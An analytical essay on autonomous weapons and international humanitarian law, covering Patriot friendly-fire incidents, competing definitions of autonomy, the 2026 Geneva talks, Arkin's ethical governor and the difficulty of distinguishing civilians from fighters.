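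Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a ground radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which homed in on the radar's emissions as designed and hit a Patriot radar belonging to the pilot's own side. No one was hurt.

Both Patriot shootdowns were, in a sense, failures in executing a decision rather than in making it. People had decided that Patriot units could destroy missiles heading for the forces they protected, which seems sound. Neither the soldiers nor the computer decided that allied aircraft were acceptable targets, so a machine that was better at applying the principles of war would not have prevented either shootdown.

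But the two failures are different. In Scharre's account of the F/A-18, the system tracked something that wasn't there, which is an ordinary sensor error. In the Tornado case, the aircraft did meet the program's criteria, but those criteria described many more things than the missiles they were meant to identify. So even when the target class and the matching are both right, an attack can fall outside the decision if someone translated the class into a signature badly. People do this translation long before the battle, and they may know little about where the weapon will operate.

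Some of the fault arguably lay further up, with whoever chose to use such a system in skies full of friendly aircraft. In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for these conditions.

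A signature's reliability depends on what else is around as well as on the sensor. Suppose, for illustration, that the system recognises every real missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. With 41,000 friendly flights and nine real missiles, it would raise about four false alarms and nine correct ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be for allied aircraft. If it mistook one flight in 1,000, it would raise 41 false alarms, or more than four for every real missile. The same signature would work very well in a war with hundreds of incoming missiles and hardly any friendly aircraft.

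Choosing when and where to rely on a signature is therefore a decision about risk, and it belongs to commanders. It is still different from deciding what may be attacked. Distinction and proportionality protect civilians rather than friendly pilots, so shooting down an ally doesn't in itself breach them. But a civilian aircraft with a similar flight path and a broken transponder could also have been shot down.

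The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, better identification and a better shared picture of the airspace. More operator involvement probably wouldn't help much without the other two. The crew that shot down the Tornado was trained and could have held fire, but almost everything it knew about the aircraft came from the system that had misclassified it. People face the same difficulty when software only proposes targets to them.

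### Which of these weapons are autonomous?

Governments disagree about whether weapons like these count as autonomous, and the disagreement is partly about the difference between generating and executing.

The US Department of Defense defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and, as of March 2026, had last revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, whereas a semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups "selected by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator". Dropping "human" changes little because, as Sari notes, the directive defines an operator as a person.

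The Congressional Research Service notes that these definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The same weapon can therefore change category depending on how it is used. The directive counts a homing missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will have only their chosen target in view. By this standard, an acoustic torpedo is semi-autonomous when fired at a lone destroyer but seems autonomous when fired towards a convoy that the crew has not seen.

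Phalanx in automatic mode is clearly autonomous under the directive, but it belongs to a subcategory of weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they don't select people as targets.

The British definition was far more demanding. The Ministry of Defence's doctrine on unmanned aircraft (2017) reserved the word "autonomous" for a system capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of using that understanding to choose a course of action. Neither the Harpy nor the tank-hunting drone can understand intent, so neither would qualify. A weapon would have to be able to follow an order such as "stop the enemy's advance". This definition allowed the ministry to state that it had no autonomous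 weapons and did not intend to develop any. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from those of most other governments, and the government later told another Lords committee that it had no official definition.

How plausible it is to claim, as Leveringhaus does, that autonomous weapons only execute targeting decisions depends on how such weapons are defined. Under the American definition, the claim is plausible for nearly everything in use. A machine that met the British standard, however, would probably generate targeting decisions itself, so it would be odd to argue that it only executes them.

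The ICRC's 2021 position covers nearly the same weapons as the American definition but also explains how they work. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised "target profile", so the user doesn't choose the specific target. The ICRC recommended banning weapons that have unpredictable effects or that target people. For the rest, it recommended nearly the same conditions under which attacking by signature works: limiting targets to military objectives by nature, restricting the duration, area and scale of use, keeping the weapons away from civilians, and ensuring that people could supervise them and step in.

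It also helps explain the proposed ban on targeting people. Nothing that a sensor can easily measure shows whether a person is a civilian, a fighter or a soldier who has just surrendered. In its 2026 working paper, the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon of this kind would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on people.

The definitions give roughly these results for the weapons discussed so far. The last column follows the Geneva expert group's text as its chair explained it in September 2026.

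| Weapon and use | US directive | British doctrine, 2017 | ICRC, 2021 | Geneva group, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic torpedo fired at one identified ship | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Probably not autonomous | Probably not autonomous |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous, with supervision | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Harpy sent to search an area | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
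| Imagined weapon told to stop the enemy's advance by whatever attacks are needed | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

### "Identify, select, and engage"

The Geneva expert group set up by the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. In September 2025 its draft still described weapons that can "select and engage" a target. Whether to add "identify" was among the most debated issues at that month's session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) included all three verbs, as did the draft of June 2026.

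Adding "identify" could narrow the definition. If a weapon must identify, select and engage targets by itself to be covered, a government might argue that its weapon is excluded because a human helped with the identification. In a Lieber Institute post, Sari recommends dropping "identify" for a related reason. People always do part of the identifying, since they choose the target class and build the profile, and the machine does the rest when it matches an object to that profile. Neither identifying nor selecting is a single act that people could hand over entirely to a machine. Sari would return to "select and engage" and treat identification as part of selection.

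The June draft also required people to ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari says this could mean either that a human must answer for the assessment or that a human must carry out every part of it. He rejects the second reading because, given his view of the duty to verify, it would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. The ICRC, however, holds that machines may not make legal determinations, and in a 2025 position paper it asks users to satisfy themselves at activation that every possible strike will be lawful. This seems achievable for a Phalanx far out at sea, but it is much harder for a munition that will search farmland all afternoon.

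The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Much of the argument over the definition concerned word order in the draft's exclusion for attacks in which people determine the specific target or group of targets. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, suggested writing "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript, Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets". Its delegate worried that the chair's wording might exclude a system from the definition if it picks individual targets from a broader category, and argued that human control should not end with defining the category. Ireland, Brazil and Pakistan also saw a loophole in the sentence.

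An automatic United Nations transcript records the interpretation in den Bosch gave shortly before the group adopted the report. Under this interpretation, a "specific group" is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A weapon that itself determines what to attack within a class of targets still counts as autonomous. An order to "attack those five tanks" would therefore take a weapon outside the definition, while an order to "attack any enemy tank in this area until 18:00" would not.

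The chair added that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or main function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them. On this reading, a Patriot battery would probably meet the definition even while its crew approved every shot, because it can also fire automatically.

At the same meeting, Turkey stated that it accepted the text on the understanding that weapons may perform autonomous functions within limits a human has authorised beforehand, and that the references to control do not require constant direct human control. This is close to Leveringhaus's description of a machine that carries out a decision. Turkey also opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

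The United States objected to the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The final report still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes. The group adopted the report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, but the official date is 4 September because the delegates had stopped the clock. The report is non-binding. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* puts the number of states in the convention at 128.

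Human Rights Watch reports that, in the negotiations to reach consensus, Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, and the design and development of weapons. An earlier draft had also restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, but that provision was already gone by August, when the ICRC asked for it to be restored. These losses are serious for weapons that attack by signature, because a reliable signature and a class of targets that stays lawful keep the machine within the human decision. In den Bosch later told delegates that the report does require that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparations. That requirement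 may cover some of what was removed, but it is vaguer.

The report recommended that the Review Conference in November endorse the elements and decide how the work should continue. By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Austria's delegate argued at the United Nations preparatory meeting that another mandate only for discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The convention works by consensus, so the majority could not outvote the objectors.

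The conference lasted five days and ended at about 4:30 in the morning on 21 November. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that Russia had held up the first day by objecting to the agenda and that the United States had proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate". He expects the talks to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate.

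Anews reports that the group may also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee the month before.

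## The ethical governor: a design for a machine that checks its own attacks

With the weapons described so far, people have to apply distinction and proportionality in advance. In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed having the weapon do some of this itself. Communications of the ACM reported that the US Army Research Office funded the project with a three-year, $300,000 grant, and that it was unclear whether the Defense Department would ever use the result. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" that would keep a robot's use of force within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A technical report set out the design in 2007, and a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, followed in 2009. Arkin's laboratory built a prototype but tested it only in simulation.

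The central component is the ethical governor, which Arkin named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and every proposal to use lethal force has to pass through it.

### From a proposed attack to permission to fire

Suppose the robot's controller proposes to attack an object. The perception system has already given the object a label, such as "combatant", and a number λ for how certain the label is. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ for each kind of label. If λ is below τ, the robot is not allowed to fire, though it can move to get a better look.

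The governor then checks a list of prohibitions that programmers derived from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Each prohibition is a logical condition with a plain-language explanation attached. If any of these conditions is true of the situation, the governor blocks the attack.

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue that a robot should use lethal force only if the force is permissible and the mission also obliges the robot to use it. At least one obligation, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", must therefore apply. People write the obligations for each mission, name the target classes and mark out the kill zones, which are the areas where the robot may fire. This means the robot can't attack a target that nobody told it to attack, even if the target is lawful.

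The last step estimates the harm to civilians. In simplified notation, the robot may fire only if

λ ≥ τ, every F is false, at least one O is true, and H ≤ h(n).

Here F stands for a prohibition and O for an obligation. H is the estimated civilian harm, n is the target's military priority on a scale from 1 to 5, and h(n) is the most harm allowed for a target of that priority. The prototype takes h(n) from a small table: priority 1 allows no civilian harm, priority 2 allows low harm, priorities 3 and 4 allow medium harm, and priority 5 allows high harm. Arkin's team made these values up for the demonstration. A real version would need a similar table, and whoever filled it in would be deciding much of what counts as proportionate in every later attack.

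### A gathering at a cemetery

One test scenario is based on a September 2006 Associated Press report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. In the simulation, an armed drone flies a set route with permission to attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. It finds a gathering in a cemetery in the first zone. For this test, the controller always proposes to attack an identified enemy, so it proposes an attack, and the governor blocks it.

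Most of what the governor needs to reach this result comes from elsewhere:

| Item | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The boundaries of the kill zone | People, before the mission |
| The instruction to attack enemy gatherings | People, before the mission |
| The rule protecting cultural landmarks | People, who wrote it into the software |
| The cemetery's position and its status as a landmark | Information supplied for the mission |
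| "These are enemy soldiers", with a certainty | The simulated perception system |
| The gathering is in the kill zone and near the landmark | The software, by comparing positions |
| The attack is forbidden | The software, by applying the rule |

The rule in the last row has the form "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark". Both parts are true, so the prohibition applies.

The rule's plain-language description forbids attacks on cultural property itself, such as buildings dedicated to religion or art, but the coded version forbids attacking anything close to such property. That is stricter than the law, which doesn't automatically protect soldiers near a monument. The added caution may be sensible, but someone chose it when translating the law into code, as with the Patriot's criteria.

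A second scenario tests the estimate of civilian harm. The drone finds an enemy convoy near a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out an attack altogether and an obligation requires one, so the software looks for an acceptable way to attack. It starts with the most effective weapon, a 500-pound guided bomb, and tries different release points. It discards those that would damage the hospital or the flats and chooses one that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi. The governor then permits the attack.

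The search is flawed because it stops at the first weapon that causes an acceptable amount of harm. In the prototype's invented figures, the bomb has a 90% chance of stopping a small convoy and endangers civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile has a 20% chance and endangers civilians within 20 feet. The drone carries four Hellfires, which together would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) if each missile's chance were independent of the others. A commander might or might not accept those odds to spare the taxi, but the software never compares the two options, despite the duty in article 57 to minimise civilian harm.

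### The operator's signature

Arkin and colleagues' answer to Sparrow's responsibility gap is a program called the responsibility advisor, which makes people accept responsibility before the mission starts.

The operator logs in with a name, a military ID and the date of their last training, and picks a mission that a commander has approved. The program displays the mission's obligations one at a time, with related cases from the news, and the operator has to accept each obligation. It does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to take responsibility for the mission, and the program passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

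Arkin and colleagues also place responsibility on those who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code. They admit that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem, but it does clearly record who accepted what. Holding the operator responsible seems fair for the obligations, which the operator has read, but less fair if the perception system labels a farmer as a combatant, because nothing on the advisor's screens would have warned the operator.

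The operator can also override the governor, either to stop an attack it has allowed or to force one it has blocked. One person can stop an attack at once without giving a reason, but forcing one takes two authorised people, who must read and check off each prohibition they are about to break. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the option to force an attack, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

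### Would it behave better than soldiers?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin is convinced robots can behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, though he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure. It needn't have the anger or fear that clouds soldiers' judgement, and it could combine information from many sensors much faster than a person can.

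Arkin also thinks robots could avoid a mistake people make under stress, which is to fit new information to what they already believe. This may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But the Patriot incidents suggest that machines can make a similar mistake, since a program's criteria can contain its designers' expectations.

The case against soldiers rests largely on a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. Arkin quotes these findings, among others:

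- About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, which meant hitting or kicking them, or damaging or destroying Iraqi property, when it was not necessary.
- Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.
- 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents.
- 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

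Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants.

These figures reflect badly on soldiers, but they cover only one side of the comparison with robots. Most of them concern attitudes, or misconduct such as kicking someone, which has little to do with choosing targets, and none measures how often soldiers attack the wrong people. There are no figures for the robots because the governor has run only in simulation. Arkin concedes that it is too early to tell whether the venture will succeed, so the claim is best read as a forecast.

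Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, draws a different lesson from the same survey in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). He argues that soldiers' bad behaviour doesn't show that machines would do any better. He would rather spend the money on finding out where soldiers' ethical reasoning fails, and on better training and monitoring.

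### Labels that no sensor supplies

Sharkey's main objection concerns the governor's first input. He calls the governor a "back-end system", meaning that it has no sensors of its own and relies on information from systems that nobody has built yet. Without that information, it can't tell even an obvious civilian from a tank.

In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, Sharkey (2009) explains why such systems would be hard to build. A programmer can easily write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the instruction is useless unless the computer has a definition of a civilian and the data to apply it. Additional Protocol I defines civilians as people who don't belong to certain categories of combatant, which gives the programmer nothing to measure. Cameras and infrared sensors may show that something is a human being, but not much more.

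Sharkey gives insurgents burying their dead as an example of people a weapon shouldn't attack. In the cemetery scenario, the governor spares the Taliban fighters at the funeral because the cemetery is marked as a landmark. Nothing in its listed evidence represents a funeral. If the same people had been digging graves in an ordinary field, the landmark rule wouldn't have protected them.

Sharkey also objects to Arkin's vocabulary. The design includes a variable called "guilt", a number that rises with each recorded violation and disables the weapons once it passes a limit. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and thinks that words like "guilt" and "humane" lead lawmakers to expect moral reasoning from a simple mechanism. This seems right, although a device that disables weapons after repeated violations could be useful whatever it is called. Sharkey overstates the case in writing that the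 governor has no inference engine. The prototype ran a small logic interpreter, but it lacked a reliable supply of true statements to reason from.

Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, replies to critics in general and grants much of this. He describes the research as "baby-steps" and says profound problems remain, including how to recognise targets and people who are out of the fight. But he sees no fundamental scientific barrier to solving them. He thinks a robot only needs to obey the law better than soldiers do in narrow, well-defined situations, most likely in wars between states and not against insurgents, and that it can do this without all of a person's moral faculties. He supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards, but thinks calls for an outright ban are premature.

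In narrow cases the two are closer than they seem. Sharkey accepts that if all combatants wore clearly marked uniforms or radio tags, the problems might not differ much from those of ordinary bombing. Recognition software has also improved a lot since 2012, as the SPICE-250 bomb shows. This weakens the objection for labels like "rocket launcher", but much less for "civilian", which can depend on what a person is doing and why.

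### A commander's targeting cycle as software

The governor waits for another part of the robot to propose an attack. A design from 2022 gives that job to the software as well. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, start from the targeting cycle that NATO commanders and their staff follow and describe a program that could do the whole of it:

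1. The program uses intelligence about the situation to draw up possible attacks, each combining a target, a weapon and a way of delivering it.
2. It predicts the results of each attack and how likely they are.
3. It scores the results for military advantage and civilian harm. Human annotators first score example results, and a learning algorithm extrapolates from their scores to new ones.
4. It discards any attack that fails a legal test or falls short of the commander's goals.
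5. It ranks the remaining attacks by military advantage.

The legal tests in the fourth step are explicit rules that people can inspect, but the earlier steps may use neural networks, which are much harder to inspect. Kwik and colleagues find this acceptable because the law doesn't prescribe how commanders should estimate advantage and harm, and human estimates are subjective too. But the rules rely on the scores from the earlier steps, so if a network badly underestimates the harm, even a clear rule can approve an unlawful attack.

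The proportionality test depends heavily on the scores. An attack passes if H/A ≤ p, where H is its expected civilian harm, A is its expected military advantage, and p is the point at which harm becomes excessive. The paper gives no value for p.

Another test is meant to minimise harm and selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage (H/A). Suppose one attack has a harm of 2 and an advantage of 4, and another has a harm of 9 and an advantage of 20. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.45, so the rule selects the second attack, which does more than four times as much harm. This does not minimise harm, though one might defend the choice. Taken literally, the rule also lets only one attack through, which would leave nothing to rank in the last step.

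Kwik and colleagues present their design in a position paper, not as a working system, so later versions could repair such details. They make no claims about its feasibility. They admit that telling combatants from civilians may still be very difficult, but they expect that software will soon be able to tell military aircraft from civilian ones.

### Vetoing and selecting

There is a good argument that a machine does not make targeting decisions if it can only forbid attacks. People authorise certain attacks, and the machine's veto can remove some of them but never add any. On this view the governor works like a safety catch, and Leveringhaus could accept it while still claiming that machines only carry out decisions.

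The cemetery scenario fits this description, as would a governor on the drone ordered to "attack any enemy tank in this area until 18:00". The drone would hold fire near a clinic marked on its map. The published algorithm also covers surrender. If something else has recognised the surrender, the robot holds fire and tells friendly troops to take a prisoner. However, the governor holds fire if it is unsure what the target is, but apparently not if it doesn't know what is next to the target, such as a clinic missing from its map.

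The argument gets weaker as the order gets broader. Suppose a commander authorises attacks on "any military objective" and relies on the governor to block all others. Blocking every unlawful attack then amounts to selecting the lawful ones, so the governor alone would be applying the principle of distinction. One test is whether the order would still be acceptable with the governor switched off. An order to attack tanks in an empty area probably would be, but an order to attack "any military objective" clearly wouldn't. In the second case, the machine would be generating the decision even though all it does is block attacks.

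In the convoy scenario, the governor also does more than veto attacks. It picks the bomb and the release point, and it permits an attack that may kill the people in the taxi, whom nobody considered before launch. Leveringhaus could reply that whoever wrote the table had already accepted low civilian harm for targets of that priority, so the software only measured the harm and looked up the answer. That reply is fair if "low" means a fixed number of people and the software can count them. But the software still applied a crude version of proportionality to facts no human had seen, which is at least a small part of a targeting decision.

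The 2022 design goes much further, because it draws up the attacks itself and applies every legal test to them. If it also carried out the top-ranked attack, it would be generating targeting decisions in the full sense, whatever their quality. If a commander chose from its list instead, it would be a decision-support system, though the commander could choose only among attacks the software had drawn up and approved.

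## A child who spots for the enemy: telling who may be attacked

Arkin's governor depends on labels such as "combatant", and soldiers themselves often struggle to tell whom those labels fit. The defence analyst Paul Scharre faced such a case as a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan, in 2004 according to Drone Wars' *Book review* of his book. He describes it in a talk transcribed as Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018).

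Scharre's sniper team climbed a mountain near the Pakistani border at night to watch for Taliban fighters. At sunrise the soldiers found that they had little cover and that the nearby village knew they were there. A girl of five or six came out with a couple of goats and walked in a long circle around them, looking at them. They later realised that the chirping they had heard was her radio and that she had been reporting on them. Soon after she left, some Taliban fighters arrived. The gunfight brought out the whole village, and the team eventually had to leave.

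When the soldiers discussed what they would do if a similar situation arose, they thought they might seize the civilian and search for a radio. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre believes that the laws of war would have allowed it, that it would still have been wrong, and that a machine programmed to comply with those laws would have killed her.

This conflates what the girl was doing, what the law allowed and what the soldiers should have done. The soldiers suspected at the time that she was scouting, and they turned out to be right, but they recognised the radio only later. The fighters probably came because of her, though anyone in the village could have alerted them.

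### The girl and the three-part test

Scharre calls the girl a combatant. Strictly, she would have been a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, and such civilians lose their protection from attack only while they are taking part. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an observer would have to establish three things about her.

| Requirement | What had to be true of the girl | What the team could observe |
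|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm | She was passing on information likely to harm the team's operation | A child looking at them, and a chirping sound |
| Direct causation | Her report was an integral part of a particular attack | Nothing, until the fighters arrived |
| Belligerent nexus | The purpose of the scouting was to help the Taliban against the Americans | Very little |

Harm is the easiest of these to establish. The ICRC counts sending targeting information for an attack as military harm, and the harm only has to be likely.

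Direct causation depends on what the people at the other end of the radio were going to do. The guidance treats a lookout in an ambush as a direct participant even if the ambush would have worked without that person. The experts the ICRC consulted also discussed a woman who repeatedly peeked into a building to show attackers where troops had taken cover. For them, the decisive point was how important her information was to a particular attack. So if fighters were waiting for the girl's report, she was probably taking a direct part. If she was only telling her family about strangers on the mountain, she probably wasn't, though she would have looked the same to an observer.

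Belligerent nexus concerns the purpose of the act, and the participant's state of mind hardly matters. Scharre says the girl didn't know any better and someone had pressed her into it, but under the guidance even children and people acting under compulsion can lose their protection. The guidance excepts people who are totally unaware of their role, such as a driver who doesn't know the vehicle contains a bomb. A five-year-old sent for a walk with a radio by an adult might come close to this exception.

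If there is doubt, the attacker must presume that the person is protected. There was surely doubt before the soldiers recognised the radio. Scharre may be right that the girl was a lawful target once they had recognised it, but lawyers could dispute that. The ICRC holds that attackers may use no more force than they need. Its experts disagreed about whether soldiers must capture such a person when they can, but none of them claimed that killing is lawful when there is manifestly no military need for it. Soldiers who could have walked over and searched a small child would struggle to show such a need.

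Some military lawyers read the law more permissively. In *Totality of the Circumstances*, an article on the US Defense Department's law of war manual, Krebsbach (2017) objects that the ICRC's test gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity.

The law also doesn't oblige anyone to attack a lawful target. Scharre's claim about the machine therefore holds only if it has orders to attack everyone the law allows. Arkin's governor, for instance, would also have needed an instruction that covered the girl. A programmer could forbid all attacks on children, which would have saved her if the machine had recognised her as a child. But the programmer would have had to think of this beforehand, whereas Scharre's team left her alone without needing a rule about children.

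### A toy gun, a wounded sniper and a surrender

Human Rights Watch's 2012 report describes a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, but a machine might register only a person running towards it and two people with guns. A better camera might tell plastic from metal, but if the children were playing with a real rifle, the machine could identify the gun correctly and still misjudge the children.

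Suppose a bullet hits an enemy sniper, who slumps over the rifle. The law protects wounded fighters only if they can no longer defend themselves, and the sniper may be unconscious or may be waiting for someone to come closer. A drone could measure movement and body heat, but neither would show whether the sniper can still shoot. A soldier looking through a telescopic sight might not know either.

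Scharre doubts that machines could handle even a surrender, where the soldier is trying to make his intentions clear. Suppose a programmer tells a machine to spare anyone who raises their arms and waves a white cloth. Enemy soldiers may not know that this is the required signal, especially if their own custom is different. Those who do know can raise their arms and keep advancing. Scharre thinks that people can see through such a trick because they understand the wider situation.

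Nathan Wood, who leads a research group on military ethics in Hamburg, is more optimistic. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), he points out that the law protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so an attacker doesn't have to guess what the person intends. Recognised signals include laying down arms, raising hands and hoisting a white flag, and pilots can surrender by waggling their aircraft's wings. Wood writes that machines can recognise such patterns reliably and that some autonomous platforms already do.

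Wood seems right about what the law requires. Faked surrender is also less of a problem for a machine than Scharre suggests, since an army can accept losing a drone that holds fire too long. But frightened people don't always surrender in the recognised way, and article 41 also protects anyone the attacker *should* have recognised as out of the fight.

### Three arguments about machines

Critics use cases like these to argue that machines can't apply distinction, but the cases support three different arguments.

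One problem is that sensors miss relevant facts, as with the toy gun or a radio that nobody notices. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) shows a student holding a book that a detector mistook for a gun. The software stopped making that mistake when it also took the student's posture into account. An enemy can cause such errors on purpose. In the CFR podcast *Robots That Kill*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that changing a single pixel can be enough to fool a computer vision system.

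Another argument is that a person's status depends on intention and context, and appearance is a poor guide to either. Critics sometimes put this too strongly by suggesting that the machine would have to read minds. The ICRC's experts agreed almost unanimously that nobody can reliably determine a civilian's motives during combat, so motives can't be the test for soldiers either. But the context matters a great deal:

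- A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities. A civilian who drives the same ammunition from a factory to a port isn't. The truck is a military objective on both trips, but on the second the attacker must count the driver's death as civilian harm.
- A civilian who shoots at soldiers to stop them from looting or murdering is acting in self-defence, which lacks belligerent nexus. So even firing at troops doesn't always make someone a lawful target.
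- Scharre often saw armed men in the Afghan mountains who weren't Taliban. They carried guns to protect their property from bandits.
- Once the girl had put away the radio and gone back to herding, she would have been a protected civilian again, with the same goats on the same mountain.

*Robots That Kill* contains another of Scharre's stories. His reconnaissance unit saw a man approaching and couldn't tell whether he was a goatherd or a fighter. Scharre moved to where he could watch the man unseen and heard him talking, perhaps to the goats, to other fighters or into a radio. After a few minutes the man began to sing. Scharre thought nobody would sing a report about enemy troops, so he decided the man was harmless and left. A microphone would have picked up the singing too, but a machine would also have had to work out that it mattered. Scharre may have been wrong about the man, but he had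 a sensible reason for holding fire.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a critical report, argues that machine learning can improve targeting only by turning potential targets into objects and sorting them into categories. But soldiers must also sort people into categories to apply the principle of distinction. Machines have particular trouble with this because the legal categories often don't match the visible ones, as with the two truck drivers.

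The remaining argument is that the rules leave hard cases to judgement. The ICRC's experts couldn't agree on when, if ever, civilians who volunteer as human shields take a direct part in hostilities. They also disagreed about people who build improvised bombs for armed groups. Some thought this was like working in a munitions factory, which leaves a civilian protected from attack, while others thought it could be part of preparing a particular attack. Perfect information about a bomb-maker wouldn't settle the question, because the experts disagreed about how to apply the rule.

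### Ten thousand people, two hundred fighters

The sensor argument becomes much stronger when most of the people in an area are civilians. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 people in a district are fighters, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians.

The system will flag 190 of the 200 fighters and miss ten. It will also wrongly flag 5% of the 9,800 civilians, which is 490 people. Of the 680 people it flags, only 190, or 28%, are fighters. Although its makers could truthfully call the system 95% accurate, an army that attacked everyone it flagged would hit about five civilians for every two fighters.

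As with the Patriot's false alarms, the result depends on the proportion of real targets as well as the error rate. In every row below, the classifier still finds 95% of the fighters.

| Fighters among 10,000 people | Civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of those flagged who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 200 | 1% | 190 | 98 | 66% |
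| 200 | 0.1% | 190 | about 10 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

The classifier would have to misidentify only one civilian in a thousand to be right about 95% of the people it flags in the district. If half the people were fighters, the original classifier would do just as well. A system that performs acceptably in tests near a front line could therefore be disastrous in a town.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. A second classifier with the same error rates would confirm about 180 of the 190 fighters and wrongly confirm about 25 of the 490 civilians, which raises the share of fighters among those identified to 88%. But the mistakes probably won't be independent. A farmer with a long tool on one shoulder may look armed to both classifiers, and to a tired soldier. The arithmetic applies to human observers too, so it doesn't show that machines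 are worse than people.

The law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, but it sets no percentage for doubt. The ICRC says the standard must reflect the certainty attackers can reasonably achieve, given their intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do. If a flagged person is more likely than not to be a civilian, the flag alone can hardly remove the doubt.

### What recent tests measured

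Applying this calculation to a real weapon would require knowing how often it mistakes civilians for fighters where it will operate. Some public studies from 2025 and 2026 test image recognition for military use, but they measure something easier.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluated ready-made models on a new military dataset that included small and partly hidden objects. To make models trained on civilian images comparable, the researchers put cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single class, "vehicle", and labelled everyone in the images "person". A model could therefore score perfectly without being able to tell a bus from a tank or a civilian from a soldier.

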